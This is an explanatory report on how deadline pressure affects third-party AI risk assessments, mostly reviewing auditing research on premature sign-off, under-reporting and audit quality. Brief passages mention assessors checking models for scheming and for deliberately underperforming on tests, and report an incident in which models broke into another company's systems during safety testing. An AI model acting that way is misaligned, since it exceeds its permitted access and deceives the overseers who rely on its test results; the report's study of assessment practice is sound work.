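# Deadline pressure and the rigor of third-party AI risk assessments

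## Third-party AI risk assessments and the three kinds of time pressure

A third-party AI risk assessment is an examination of an AI model, or of the company that builds it (the developer), by an outside organisation (the assessor). Most of this work concerns the newest and most capable models, called frontier models. Assessors typically examine whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, and whether the developer's safeguards work. They often work under time pressure because the developer plans to release the model soon. Financial auditors have worked under similar pressure for far longer, and accounting researchers have studied its effects since the 1970s.

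In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification from evaluation. Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. An assessment involves either or both. They reserve "audit" for a systematic examination with deep access to non-public information. They wrote that frontier AI auditing in this sense did not yet exist, though they counted one recent review of a risk report by the developer Anthropic among the first examples of its lowest level. "Assessor" is therefore a safer term than "auditor" for the people who do this work today, and "auditor" can be kept for people who check company accounts.

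### What assessors do, and what they need from the developer

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the methods of the AI Security Institute, the UK government's assessor. The cheapest are automated tests, in which software gives the model questions or tasks and grades the answers. Some of these tests give the model tools and a long task, such as finding text hidden on a target computer. In expert red teaming, specialists spend time trying to get dangerous help from the model. The slowest method is a study that compares what human volunteers can do with the model's help to what they can do with, say, an internet search.

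The institute estimated that a round of automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests that include manual work would take one to two weeks, and full red teaming, with or without volunteers, would take several weeks. It planned to start with the quick tests and go further only if they turned up something worrying. The quick tests are weak on elicitation, which means prompting, equipping or tuning a model so that a test shows what it can do. With little elicitation, a model may score low on a test even if it has the ability being tested.

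Some assessors review a developer's tests rather than run their own. While preparing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI ran an experiment to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it through further training. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat that experiment. So, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks, and changed the experiment in response.

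The best-known private assessor is METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. TIME reported that its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she felt a neutral outside organisation should be developing tests for AI models. METR concentrates on how much a model can do by itself, including AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Among narrower specialists, SecureBio tests models' knowledge of virology, Irregular tests their ability to hack, and EquiStamp builds tests to order.

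Two government bodies do similar work. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, began building its team in November 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. An early staff member said on a Lawfare podcast that that institute's mandate included testing models before deployment. Government assessors can draw on national security expertise that private ones lack. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American bodies have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

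Assessors cannot start this work until the developer gives them material to examine. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave assessors early checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) and some of its own test results. Assessors working on biology and hacking also received versions with fewer safeguards, because if a model refuses every dangerous request, assessors learn little about what it could do if someone got round the refusals. Several organisations could read the model's written reasoning, which may contain signs that it is deliberately doing badly on a test.

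That is more access than most assessors get. Brundage and colleagues found that most could only send a model inputs and read its outputs, often on the same terms as the public. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that even those with early access often share a single connection with other testers, with capped usage.

The developer also writes much of the contract. OpenAI has its assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving it. It offers all of them payment or free use of its models, regardless of the result, though some decline. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers.

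### How a release date becomes a deadline

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on the last day of the month. Outside findings can influence the decision to release only if they arrive before that day. They are due some days earlier because the developer will also want time to check the assessor's text and summarise the findings in the system card, the document it publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The assessor needs a checkpoint close enough to the finished model for the results to apply to it, and such a checkpoint appears late in training. The testing period runs from first access to the due date. If training overruns and the release date does not move, the testing period shrinks by the length of the overrun without anyone deciding to shorten it.

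Assessors have little leverage to insist on more time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, describes developers engaging assessors at the times and depths they judge most likely to produce useful results. Brundage and colleagues, writing from outside the industry, also say that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days where they used to get weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short periods and limited access to companies giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said.

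In the United States the process was still voluntary in September 2026, when Curi described companies and officials looking for evaluators whom everyone could trust. A White House official told her that developers worried about the danger "have every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". Developers can also postpone a release to give their assessors another fortnight. Pressure to require audits is growing. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want AI audits to be mandatory.

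Some outside work has no release deadline. METR helped to investigate an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models, during safety testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as embedded assessors with access to some of its internal models and training processes. The scheme's limits drew criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

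### Four terms from auditing

In a financial audit, outside accountants check the accounts that a company gives its investors. Junior and senior auditors do most of the fieldwork under a manager. A partner of the audit firm leads the audit and is responsible for it under *AS 2101*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is the American regulator that writes the rules for audits of listed companies and inspects the firms that do them.

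The team works from an audit programme, which AccountingTools' *Audit program definition* describes as a checklist of the procedures an auditor must follow to complete the audit. For example, one step might require a junior auditor to write to forty customers and ask whether they owe what the company's books show. Under OAG's *4070 Audit Programs*, which Canada's Auditor General uses, the programme also lists who is responsible for what and gives an estimated budget and timeline for each step, so one document can set out both the required work and the time allowed for it.

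As auditors work, they compile working papers, which are the letters, schedules, memoranda and calculations that record what they did and found. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires these papers to show that the work was performed, who performed it, who reviewed it and when. An experienced auditor with no connection to the job must be able to understand from the papers what the team did and concluded.

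Signing off a step means marking it as done, usually with initials and a date. This takes a second and proves little by itself. In the background notes to the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the board warned that signed-off programmes should generally not be the only record that someone performed a procedure, and that working papers should support the initials. The board had first proposed to presume that undocumented work had not happened, but it dropped that wording after commenters objected that courts might adopt the presumption. It still required other persuasive evidence that the work was done, and an auditor's spoken assurance does not count. The strictness makes sense because the partner cannot redo the fieldwork and relies on papers that other people prepared.

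The part of an audit that outsiders see is the opinion, the auditor's formal conclusion on whether the accounts give a fair picture of the company's finances. Under the PCAOB's standard, the team must complete all necessary procedures and gather enough evidence before it releases the report containing that opinion, even when the deadline is tight.

AI assessors have rough counterparts to the first three of these. They plan tests, record the runs and track which tests are complete. They have no settled counterpart to the audit opinion. Standards for how developers and assessors should work together are at an early stage, and the AI Security Institute thought the science too young for an assessment to certify a model as safe. An AI assessor that runs out of time is therefore freer than an auditor to publish whatever it has, and readers have less basis for judging whether the work was sufficient.

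### Short of hours, short of days, short of people

"Not enough time" can mean three things. Margheim, Kelley and Pattison (2005) define two of them in *An Empirical Analysis Of The Effects Of Auditor Time Budget Pressure*. Time budget pressure arises when the audit firm allots too few paid hours for the procedures it has specified. Deadline pressure arises when the work is hard to finish by a required date. To study the two separately, they wrote a fictional case about the audit of a small software company, a four-week job for one senior and one junior auditor. In one version, the client had negotiated the fee down by 20 percent and the audit manager had cut the budgeted hours to match. In another, the client was in merger talks and wanted the audited accounts early, which cut the time between the start of fieldwork and the due date by about 20 percent. They concluded that research must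 separate the two pressures to explain how time affects auditors.

The case also shows that the audit firm sets the hours, partly with the fee in mind, while the client sets the date within the filing deadlines that bind listed companies. *Auditor time budget pressure* (1996) likewise examined clients' fee expectations as an influence on whether auditors could meet their budgets. In Kelly, Margheim and Pattison's *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure Versus Time Budget*, senior auditors reported deadline pressure more often than budget pressure over the previous year, while junior staff reported both about equally often.

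Workload pressure arises when several jobs need the same people at once. In auditing, this happens because many companies end their financial year in December. The share is more than 90 percent of listed companies in South Korea and continental Europe and over 65 percent in the United States, according to Heo, Kwon and Tan, in *Auditors’ Responses to Workload Imbalance and the Impact on Audit Quality*. Their deadlines therefore fall together, and audit firms must spread their staff across many jobs in the first three months of the year. Heo and colleagues count a date as busy for a firm when more than a fifth of its clients have audits in progress. López and Peters (2012), in *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, look instead at how many of an auditor's clients share a year-end. No single client causes the overlap, but the audit firm decides how many clients to accept and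 how many people to employ.

In an AI assessment, the assessor's managers set the paid hours, which are funded by grants, public money or the developer's fee. The developer sets the deadline. Workload pressure comes from the combined release plans of several developers and the small number of assessors. Developers have no shared year-end, so pile-ups are harder to foresee. Two rivals hurrying to release in the same fortnight may need the same few specialists at short notice.

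An example shows how the three kinds of time pressure differ. If an assessment needs 400 person-hours, four people working 40 hours a week can finish it in two and a half weeks. In one week, they can do 160 hours of the work, or 40 percent.

Suppose first that the limit is the number of paid hours. The findings are due in three weeks, which gives the four people 480 hours. The testing needs 400, but the budget covers only 320, so the money runs out after two weeks, with 80 hours of testing left and a week to go before the deadline. Postponing the release would not help. The assessor can find money for another 80 hours or cut the test plan. Or each of the four can work 20 unpaid hours and leave them off the timesheet, which researchers call under-reporting of time. Margheim and colleagues include under-reporting in their account of budget pressure. In their view, this pressure can exist only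 where people have spare time before the deadline to do unpaid work.

If all 400 hours are funded but the assessor has only one week between getting access and delivering its findings, the deadline becomes the constraint. The team of four can work 160 hours in that week, leaving 240 funded hours undone. Extra money helps only if it buys extra people. Ten people could supply 400 hours in a week, provided that the assessor can find six more with the right skills, the developer will give them access, and the work can be divided among ten people. Otherwise, completing all 400 hours would delay the findings by a week and a half.

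In the last version, the budget is 400 hours and the testing period is two and a half weeks, which gives the four people exactly enough time. But a second developer asks for a 400-hour assessment over the same dates, so they now have 800 hours of work and only 400 hours to do it. If they split their time evenly, each developer gets half an assessment, even though neither cut its budget or moved its date. If the second assessment had started two and a half weeks later, both developers would have received a full one.

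Leaving unpaid work aside, a simple formula covers all of these cases:

hours of work done = the smallest of P, B and (N × h × W − C)

Here P is the hours the job needs, B the hours the budget covers, N the number of people, h the hours each works in a week, W the length of the testing period in weeks, and C the hours that other clients take. Easing a constraint helps only if it raises the smallest term. If the budget covers 320 hours and the testing period is one week, the team works 160 hours, and raising the budget to 400 hours adds nothing. If the budget covers 320 hours and the testing period is three weeks, a fourth week adds nothing.

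The formula is too optimistic about real AI assessments in one respect, because it counts an hour of anyone's time as an hour of progress. Much of the work consists of long test runs on the developer's model, through a connection that may be capped and shared. A team that has used up its allowance by noon has to wait, even if it has more people or pays them more. It needs a higher cap or more days, and the developer decides whether to grant either.

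## Premature sign-off and other shortcuts auditors take

When an audit team has fewer hours than its programme needs, some of the planned work will not get done. A manager can deal with this openly by cutting a step, adding people or asking for a later date. Often, though, the problem is left to a junior or senior auditor who has used up the hours for a step without finishing it and still has to initial it.

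Premature sign-off means recording a required step as complete without doing it, replacing it with another step, or noting the omission. Suppose a junior auditor is required to write to forty customers and ask what they owe, but she writes to none of them. If a colleague has checked the same balances by tracing the customers' later payments, that check covers the gap. If she notes in the working papers that she ran out of time, the partner can decide what to do. If neither happens and she initials the step anyway, she has signed off prematurely, and the partner will rely on evidence that does not exist.

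Other shortcuts leave some evidence in the file, but it is weaker than it should be. An auditor might accept the client's thin explanation when a customer writes back that he owes nothing, replace customers who are hard to trace with easy ones, or send fifteen letters where the programme requires forty. Researchers count all of these, along with premature sign-off, as reduced-quality acts. They can be hard to distinguish from sound judgement, because a small sample can be right where the risk of error is low. In *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour* (Nehme, Michael and Haslam, 2022), one senior manager said that auditors concentrate on risky areas because that is their job, not to save time.

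Unlike premature sign-off, under-reporting time falsifies the timesheet but leaves the audit evidence sound. For example, an auditor might send all forty letters, chase the replies over a weekend, and record eight hours instead of fourteen. Sweeney and Pierce (2006), in *Good hours, bad hours and auditors' defence mechanisms in audit firms*, interviewed partners and seniors at the largest firms and found that manipulating time records covers several behaviours.

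McNair (1991) asked 150 junior American auditors about ten ways of coping with a tight budget. In *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe*, Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues (2002) compared the answers with the penalty that audit firms enforced for each method.

| Way of coping | Auditors who admitted it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Moving time between tasks | 79% | None |
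| Taking work home without charging for it | 67% | None |
| Under-reporting time | 63% | None |
| Accepting a weak explanation from the client | 60% | Counselling |
| Moving client hours to office time | 54% | Counselling |
| Moving time between clients | 48% | Counselling |
| Leaving a technical question unresearched | 45% | Counselling |
| Not pursuing questionable items | 43% | Counselling |
| Superficial review | 35% | Dismissal |
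| Premature sign-off | 21% | Dismissal |

Arnold and colleagues interpret this to mean that fewer auditors commit an offence the more serious it is and the heavier its penalty. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if auditors were just less willing to admit to things that could get them sacked.

### Why an auditor would sign for work not done

The saving is certain and immediate, while the cost comes later, if it comes at all. In rough terms, skipping a step pays for the auditor when

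hours saved > chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught

where the cost is also in hours. Suppose the step would take six hours, a reviewer has one chance in fifty of noticing, and getting caught would mean the equivalent of 200 hours of trouble. The expected cost is four hours, so skipping comes out ahead by two. If getting caught meant dismissal, which the auditor might put at 1,000 hours, the expected cost would be twenty hours and skipping would be a bad bet. The harm to investors who rely on wrong accounts does not enter the sum.

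Auditors who sign off on a step they skipped are unlikely to be caught, partly because most audit steps turn up no problems. Skipping one of these steps usually has no consequence that would later expose it. A reviewer who looks for the supporting papers may notice that they are missing, but some steps produce few papers even when done properly.

In 1976 John Grant Rhode surveyed American auditors for the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities, which their professional institute had set up. The commission's *Report, Conclusions, and Recommendations* (1978) includes the results. Respondents listed steps that leave little documentation among those most likely to be signed off prematurely. They also thought that people who sign off without being satisfied with their work worry most about a supervisor finding out.

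The consequences of skipping an audit step varied widely. Among respondents, 291 said the auditor had to go back and complete the step, 159 said the auditor was dismissed or left, and 157 reported a reprimand or counselling. But 152 said superiors had accepted the reasons and done nothing, and 208 said nobody had discovered the omission. *Perceived Adverse Consequences of Quality Threatening Behaviour in Audit Firms* reports interviews in 2000 with 25 audit seniors at four large firms in Ireland, who saw few bad consequences from shortcuts.

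Supervisors do not always want to catch shortcuts, since they have budgets to meet too. More than a tenth of Rhode's respondents said that senior staff had told them to sign off on a step they had not finished, without noting the omission. Hyatt and Taylor (2013) found that supervisors were more likely to report a false sign-off when the junior had been under little budget pressure, perhaps because a supervisor who knows the hours were too few feels that the junior had an excuse.

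Auditors who are short of time have honest options. Bernardi and Arnold (1996), in *Auditor Underreporting and Premature Sign-Off*, list asking for a larger budget and finding a quicker procedure that gives the same evidence. An auditor can also do the work and report the overrun. But a majority of Rhode's respondents believed they had to meet time budgets to advance in their firm, so auditors may expect reporting an overrun to hurt their chances of promotion.

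### How unrecorded hours tighten the next budget

Working unpaid is usually the conscientious choice for this year's audit, but it can leave next year's budget too small. Suppose a step takes 50 hours and the budget allows 40. The auditor works 50 and records 40. A year later, the manager concludes from the timesheets that 40 hours were enough and starts the new budget there. If the client then negotiates a tenth off the fee and the manager cuts the hours to match, the new budget is 36 hours. If the auditor had recorded all 50 hours, the manager would have started from 50 and cut to 45.

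The work now exceeds the budget by 14 hours, up from 10. An auditor who was willing to give up one weekend may not be willing to give up two, so premature sign-off becomes more attractive. A colleague who does the same work and records every hour looks slow by comparison.

The Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities described this loop in 1978. It noted that firms do not bill for unrecorded time, that the partner receives wrong information, and that the problem worsens the following year because supervisors promote people for the wrong kind of performance. Arnold and colleagues add that firms using records that omit these hours will bid too low for new audits. Bernardi and Arnold consider the main danger to be that under-reporting produces budgets nobody can meet, which lead to premature sign-off.

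The evidence supports the parts of this argument better than the whole. Fifty-five percent of Rhode's respondents said they reacted to time pressure by finishing required procedures on their own time without reporting the hours. According to Nehme and colleagues' summary of Otley and Pierce's Irish research, teams would have met their budgets far less often if seniors had not under-reported time and cut quality. But these researchers questioned auditors once and did not follow one client's budget from year to year, so we can only infer how quickly under-reporting tightens later budgets and whether managers correct for it.

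### What auditors admit in surveys

Later researchers still start from Rhode's survey. He sent questionnaires to 2,016 members of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants who had at least two years of audit experience and had agreed to take part. He received 1,526 replies, 1,126 from people still in public accounting and 400 from people who had left. He asked whether they had ever signed off on a required step they had not finished, when no other step made up for it and they left no note of the gap. Fifty-eight percent of those still in practice and 60 percent of those who had left said yes.

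The survey asked whether auditors had ever signed off prematurely, so its count would include a partner who did so once as a trainee twenty years earlier. About 80 percent of those who had done it said that it had happened fewer than ten times and that they were still satisfied with the extent of the examination. The Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities nevertheless called premature sign-off the most serious deficiency in the survey, because partners base their final decisions on signed programmes and working papers.

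Rhode also asked about reasons. Among practising auditors, 22 percent had signed off an undone step because of a time budget and 12 percent because of a client's deadline. Together these groups make up at most 34 percent, so at least 24 percent of practising auditors had signed off undone work without blaming a budget or a deadline. Many auditors skipped steps because they thought them pointless, and respondents listed this judgement among the most common circumstances in which auditors sign off prematurely.

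Raghunathan (1991), in *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, surveyed staff of the Big Eight, then the largest audit firms. Of 409 respondents, 85 percent said they had signed off prematurely never, very rarely or rarely. According to Arnold and colleagues, about 58 percent of the respondents had done it at some point in their careers, which matches Rhode's figure. If the 85 and 58 percent figures are both right, roughly 42 percent had never done it, 43 percent had done it rarely or very rarely, and 15 percent had done it more often. The results can sound reassuring or alarming depending on whether the middle group is combined with those who never did it or those who did it more often.

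Raghunathan's respondents most often attributed premature sign-off to the belief that a step was not essential and to lack of time. Senior staff appeared most likely to do it, usually citing low risk. Some were experienced auditors, rather than overwhelmed trainees, who were overruling an audit programme they thought excessive. They may often have been right that the step was not needed, but they still left the partner with a false record.

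Reckers, Wheeler and Wong-On-Wing (1997) found a higher rate. Of the 119 American seniors they surveyed, 78 percent admitted to at least one premature sign-off in the previous year alone. Arnold and colleagues suggest that the situation may have been getting worse, but the two figures do not establish a trend, because Reckers and his co-authors surveyed only seniors, the group Raghunathan had found most prone to premature sign-off.

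In *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices*, Willett and Page (1996) wrote to accountants in Britain who had just passed their final professional exams to ask about irregular practices similar to premature sign-off. They found what they called an appreciable incidence. These practices were associated with budget pressure, a belief that the firm's culture accepted shortcuts, and work that felt unimportant. Arnold and colleagues report that the sample was 112 and that the reasons for considering irregular methods included budget pressure (60.5 percent), unimportant work (41.1 percent) and boring work (30.3 percent).

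For *The Operation of Control-Systems in Large Audit Firms*, Otley and Pierce (1996) sent a postal survey to every audit senior in three of the Big Six firms in Ireland. They found under-reporting, premature sign-off and other acts that reduced audit quality. In their companion paper, *Auditor time budget pressure*, they reported that this behaviour increased sharply as budgets came to seem unattainable. So a moderate budget cut may do little harm, while a further cut of the same size does a lot.

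The same link appears in small firms. Svanström (2016), in *Time Pressure, Training Activities and Dysfunctional Auditor Behaviour*, surveyed 235 certified auditors in small Swedish firms, all with the experience and authority to sign audit reports. Those who felt more time pressure reported more shortcuts, and those who attended more workshops and seminars reported fewer. Svanström points out that auditors may accept a client's weak explanation because they don't know enough to see that it is weak.

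The most recent large-firm survey, by Nehme and colleagues, had milder results. They collected 145 usable questionnaires from Big Four staff in the UK, from trainees to partners. Respondents rated statements about auditors in general from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), so a mean near 3 indicates no clear view. They agreed that auditors on a tight budget do chargeable work in their personal time (mean 2.01) and that seniors and juniors knowingly under-report (2.40). They agreed more strongly that auditors should not under-report even when budgets are tight (1.69).

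Answers about premature sign-off depended on the wording. A statement close to Rhode's definition scored 3.17, which is nearly neutral. Respondents disagreed more (3.89) with a blunter statement that auditors on a tight budget declare in their working papers that they performed a control they did not perform. The two statements describe much the same act, but the second makes it sound like lying. Trainees rejected the blunt statement more firmly than experienced staff did (4.19 against 3.72). Nehme and colleagues think that experienced auditors may have seen or suspected false sign-offs while reviewing trainees' work. Trainees also have more reason to deny the practice, since they do most of the fieldwork.

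These are averages of opinion and cannot be turned into a rate. The mean could be 3.89 even if most auditors never make a false declaration and a few make them often.

### Budgets compared with deadlines

AI assessors usually work towards a release date, so it matters whether auditors cut corners because of deadlines or only because of budgets. Rhode's respondents blamed budgets more. Of those respondents, 22 percent had signed off prematurely because of budgets and 12 percent because of deadlines. When he asked an open question about what mainly motivates people to do this, budget pressure came up in 633 answers and client deadlines in 130.

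In Kelley and colleagues' 1999 survey, senior auditors had felt deadline pressure more often than budget pressure, and mostly found it more stressful. Junior staff found the two about equally stressful. Yet both groups associated budget pressure more closely than deadline pressure with reduced audit quality, lower job satisfaction and under-reporting.

For under-reporting, this is almost true by definition, because nobody can work unpaid hours without time to spare before the deadline. The result for audit quality needs another explanation, perhaps that a team facing a hard deadline can often get more staff or paid overtime, while a team on a tight budget cannot. Nehme and colleagues cite an Irish study by Pierce and Sweeney (2004) that found budgets less important than earlier researchers had thought and treated deadlines as a significant threat to quality. Auditors there could cope with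 tight targets when the firm had staff to spare, but not when it was short-staffed.

The British auditors responded to the statement about false declarations almost identically for budget pressure (3.89) and deadline pressure (3.97). They tended to agree that deadline pressure interferes with the proper conduct of an audit (2.57) and that superiors ask them to work faster to meet deadlines (2.32). Trainees agreed with the second statement more than the superiors did.

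Margheim and colleagues used the software-company case to test both pressures together, tightening the budget, the deadline or both. They sent out 460 copies and got 135 back. Respondents estimated how likely the fictional auditors were to take various shortcuts and make careless mistakes. Each kind of pressure worsened the expected behaviour, and the effects added up when both were present. Stress rose sharply with one kind of pressure but little more with the second, so an auditor facing both may take more shortcuts without feeling much more stressed.

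The Cohen Commission's staff got a different impression from court cases about failed audits. They saw signs of deadline pressure in the cases but found no failure they could attribute to a time budget. However, they did not interview the audit teams, and they thought only interviews would have revealed budget problems.

### Experiments and invented cases

Surveys cannot separate the effect of pressure from other differences between auditors. For example, an auditor who dislikes their firm may report both tighter budgets and more shortcuts. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher sets the pressure.

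McDaniel (1990) tested the effect of time pressure directly by giving auditors a task and varying how long they had. According to Margheim and colleagues' summary, auditors with less time got through more work per hour but did it less well. However, Choo (1995) and Glover (1997) found that going from low to moderate deadline pressure improved auditors' judgement because they paid less attention to irrelevant information. In Choo's work, performance declined again at high pressure because auditors started to ignore relevant information as well. Generous time limits are therefore not always better, but it is hard to tell when the pressure on a team has stopped being useful.

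Coram, Ng and Woodliff (2004) studied which shortcuts auditors choose. They gave audit seniors cases that varied in budget pressure, the risk that the accounts contained an error, and the type of test. Nehme and colleagues report that budget pressure directly affected whether the seniors accepted doubtful evidence. Seniors tended to cut samples short when the risk was low, which looks like a calculated way to save effort. Accepting doubtful evidence is more worrying, because doubt about evidence is a reason to do more work.

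Gundry and Liyanarachchi's New Zealand study, *Time budget pressure, auditors' personality type* (2007), also used hypothetical audits, with either high or low budget pressure. Pressure was related to premature sign-off but not to accepting a weak explanation from a client. The latter finding fits poorly with the result on doubtful evidence, since accepting a weak explanation is much like accepting doubtful evidence. The auditors' personality type was related to both shortcuts. Gundry and Liyanarachchi concluded that budget pressure is only one of several explanations.

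Two further studies used nearly the same story. In Bernardi and Arnold's version, a senior auditor checking a client's inventory has used almost all the budgeted time but feels unable to reach an opinion without more work. The supervisor refuses to change the budget. The researchers varied whether the whole audit was slightly or well over budget, and whether the senior had a record of meeting budgets or often missing them. Each of 494 seniors and managers at five of the Big Six firms in the United States read one version and divided 100 points among the senior's possible actions. Arnold and colleagues later gave a version of the story to 170 managers and 30 partners in seven Western European countries, varying only the auditor's record.

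| Estimated chance that the auditor… | US, good record | US, poor record | Europe, good record | Europe, poor record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finishes the work and reports all the time | 34.9% | 30.5% | 26.5% | 16.9% |
| finishes the work and hides some or all of the extra time | 58.3% | 62.7% | 47.7% | 59.0% |
| does not finish the work | 6.8% | 6.8% | 25.8% | 24.1% |

In both studies, respondents expected more under-reporting of hours from auditors with a history of budget trouble, but about the same amount of premature sign-off. An auditor who already looks slow seems to work unpaid hours to protect their reputation before resorting to signing off unfinished work. In the American study, the size of the overrun made no difference by itself, but respondents thought an auditor with both a poor record and a large overrun was more likely to hide some of the extra time.

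The study cannot rule out an effect of budget pressure on premature sign-off. The researchers varied the auditor's past, but every respondent read about an auditor with too little time and a supervisor who would not give way.

Most of the jump from about 7 percent in America to about 25 percent in Europe comes from the Europeans having more options that left the work unfinished. The Americans had only one, which was to stop when the budget ran out and sign. That option received 6.8 percent in America and 6.7 percent in Europe. The Europeans had three more, in which the auditor works past the budget, still does not finish, and reports all, some or none of the extra time.

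Arnold and colleagues also report that 73 percent of respondents gave the unfinished options a chance above zero, and they compare this with the 78 percent of American seniors who had admitted to a premature sign-off within a year. But the 73 percent includes even a manager who put the chance at 5 percent. The answers also varied by country, which the researchers linked to national culture. Some of the groups they compared had only seven to nine people, so the differences between countries are shaky.

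### Evidence that other causes matter more

Malone and Roberts (1996) are the main dissenters. They found no reliable link between the budget pressure auditors felt and the reduced-quality acts they admitted to. These acts were linked to auditors' personalities and to how strong they thought the firm's quality control and penalties were.

A null result like this does not rule out deadline pressure as a cause of shortcuts. If nearly all the auditors in a sample feel pressed, pressure may be what tempts them all, but it cannot explain why only some cut corners. In that case, the difference depends on their character and the chance of getting caught. Still, the result is evidence against the simple view that more hours would be enough to stop the shortcuts.

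Svanberg and Öhman (2013) studied auditors in Sweden and put more weight on a firm's ethical culture (what its leaders reward, punish and let pass) than on time pressure. According to Nehme and colleagues, they also found that under-reporting rises with time pressure. The newly qualified accountants in Willett and Page's study had also linked shortcuts to a culture that accepted them. In a laboratory study of under-reporting, Ponemon (1992) found that pressure from peers had the largest effect. Paino and colleagues (2019) attributed shortcuts to leadership style and the review process rather than to the effort to meet budgets.

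Culture and time pressure are hard to separate because the same partners are responsible for both. A partner who accepts a low fee, sets an impossible budget and praises whoever meets it creates both time pressure and a bad culture. A survey that measures the two separately may attribute to culture an effect that began with the fee. The opposite error is also possible, because auditors who have absorbed a lax culture may find it convenient to blame the budget.

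Studies also disagree about what happens under extreme pressure. Otley and Pierce found that shortcuts rose sharply as budgets became almost unattainable. Soobaroyen and Chengabroyan (2006), working in a developing country, found that premature sign-off increased as budgets tightened but fell when they were very tight. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that an auditor facing a hopeless budget stops trying to meet it and reports the overrun, since nobody could blame one person for missing it.

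The evidence indicates that time pressure causes auditors to take shortcuts, but it is rarely the only cause. The evidence is strongest for under-reporting, where surveys and hypothetical cases agree. Auditors often cite time as a reason for premature sign-off, but they mention believing the step is pointless about as often.

### How far to trust the answers

Almost all of this evidence is self-reported by auditors. People under-report their own misconduct, and the questions were about dishonesty in records, so Rhode's 58 percent may be too low. It may instead be too high, because some respondents may have counted steps they had skipped for good reasons and forgotten to annotate.

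Auditors may not admit to taking shortcuts, so many researchers ask them what other auditors would do. Bernardi and Arnold defend this practice by citing psychological research showing that people tend to assume others behave as they do, so a guess about a colleague reveals something about the person guessing. They also cite a study by Margheim and Pany (1986), in which auditors always rated themselves as less likely to take shortcuts than a typical assistant. That gap could mean that people flatter themselves, as Bernardi and Arnold believe, but it could equally mean that they think too badly of their colleagues. Nobody in either study checked the answers against real working papers.

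Another weakness of invented cases is that respondents have no client calling, no tired colleagues and no promotion at stake, and can take as long as they need to think about a fictional auditor who has run out of time. The results are therefore better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size. The 6.8 percent of points that go to premature sign-off, for example, does not mean that auditors sign off prematurely in 6.8 percent of such situations.

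The results also depend on who responds. Only 29 percent of the auditors who received Margheim and colleagues' case returned it. Nehme and colleagues had an 87 percent response rate, but they worked with the firms and arranged visits to their offices, which may have made some respondents cautious about admitting to a sackable offence.

Most of the surveys are also old. Rhode's respondents filled in his questionnaire in 1976. Even the British survey, published in 2022, was first submitted to its journal in September 2019, so its responses predate the spread of remote work in 2020. Most of the findings on auditors and time pressure also come from the United States, as Pierce and Sweeney noted in a later Irish study.

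## Whether tighter deadlines make reviews worse

Auditors admit to taking shortcuts under time pressure, but their finished audits are not necessarily worse. A skipped step does no harm if it would have found nothing, and a partner may catch the omissions that matter. Other researchers have therefore studied later outcomes, such as whether companies had to correct their accounts or new drugs turned out to be dangerous. Their work covers both auditors and officials who review other people's products (drug regulators, patent examiners and food inspectors).

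The best test would be to pick half of a large group of reviews at random, give those reviewers less time, and compare the number of mistakes in the two halves. That would be hard to justify with real medicines or investors' money. Researchers instead look for natural experiments, in which a rule or event changes how much time some reviewers have but not others. The comparison is less reliable the more the two groups differ, and usually something besides the time has changed too.

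The studies test three separate claims. The first is that reviewers do worse work when they have less time. The second is that decisions bunch just before a particular date, and that these decisions are worse than the rest. The third is that tired or overbooked reviewers find fewer problems, even when the time allowed for each review hasn't been cut.

### Shorter deadlines for company accounts

Listed companies in the United States file an audited annual report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. They used to have 90 days from the end of their financial year to file it. The SEC cut this to 75 days in 2003 for companies above a certain size, called accelerated filers, and to 60 days in 2006 for the largest of them. Companies below that size kept the 90-day limit.

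Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, used these cuts as a natural experiment. They measured earnings quality, roughly how faithfully a company's reported profit reflects its business, and took a fall in it as a sign of a worse audit. Some companies already finished early enough to meet the new date, so the rule took no time away from their auditors. If losing time made audits worse, earnings quality should have fallen only at companies whose auditors had to finish sooner, and Lambert and colleagues found the fall at those companies. It was larger at smaller accelerated filers, and larger after the first cut than after the second.

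The second cut did less harm than the first, even though it removed a fifth of the time and the first removed only a sixth. Auditors may have learned to start earlier, or the largest companies may have had enough staff to cope. It is hard to tell which, because only the largest companies faced the second cut.

Lambert and colleagues also surveyed 32 retired audit partners. The partners cited the difficulty of receiving and evaluating complex valuations in time, such as those for derivatives, pensions and goodwill (the amount a company paid for another business above the value of its identifiable assets). They also cited the difficulty of resolving corrections to the accounts. Working faster doesn't help an auditor much with either, since both depend on other people.

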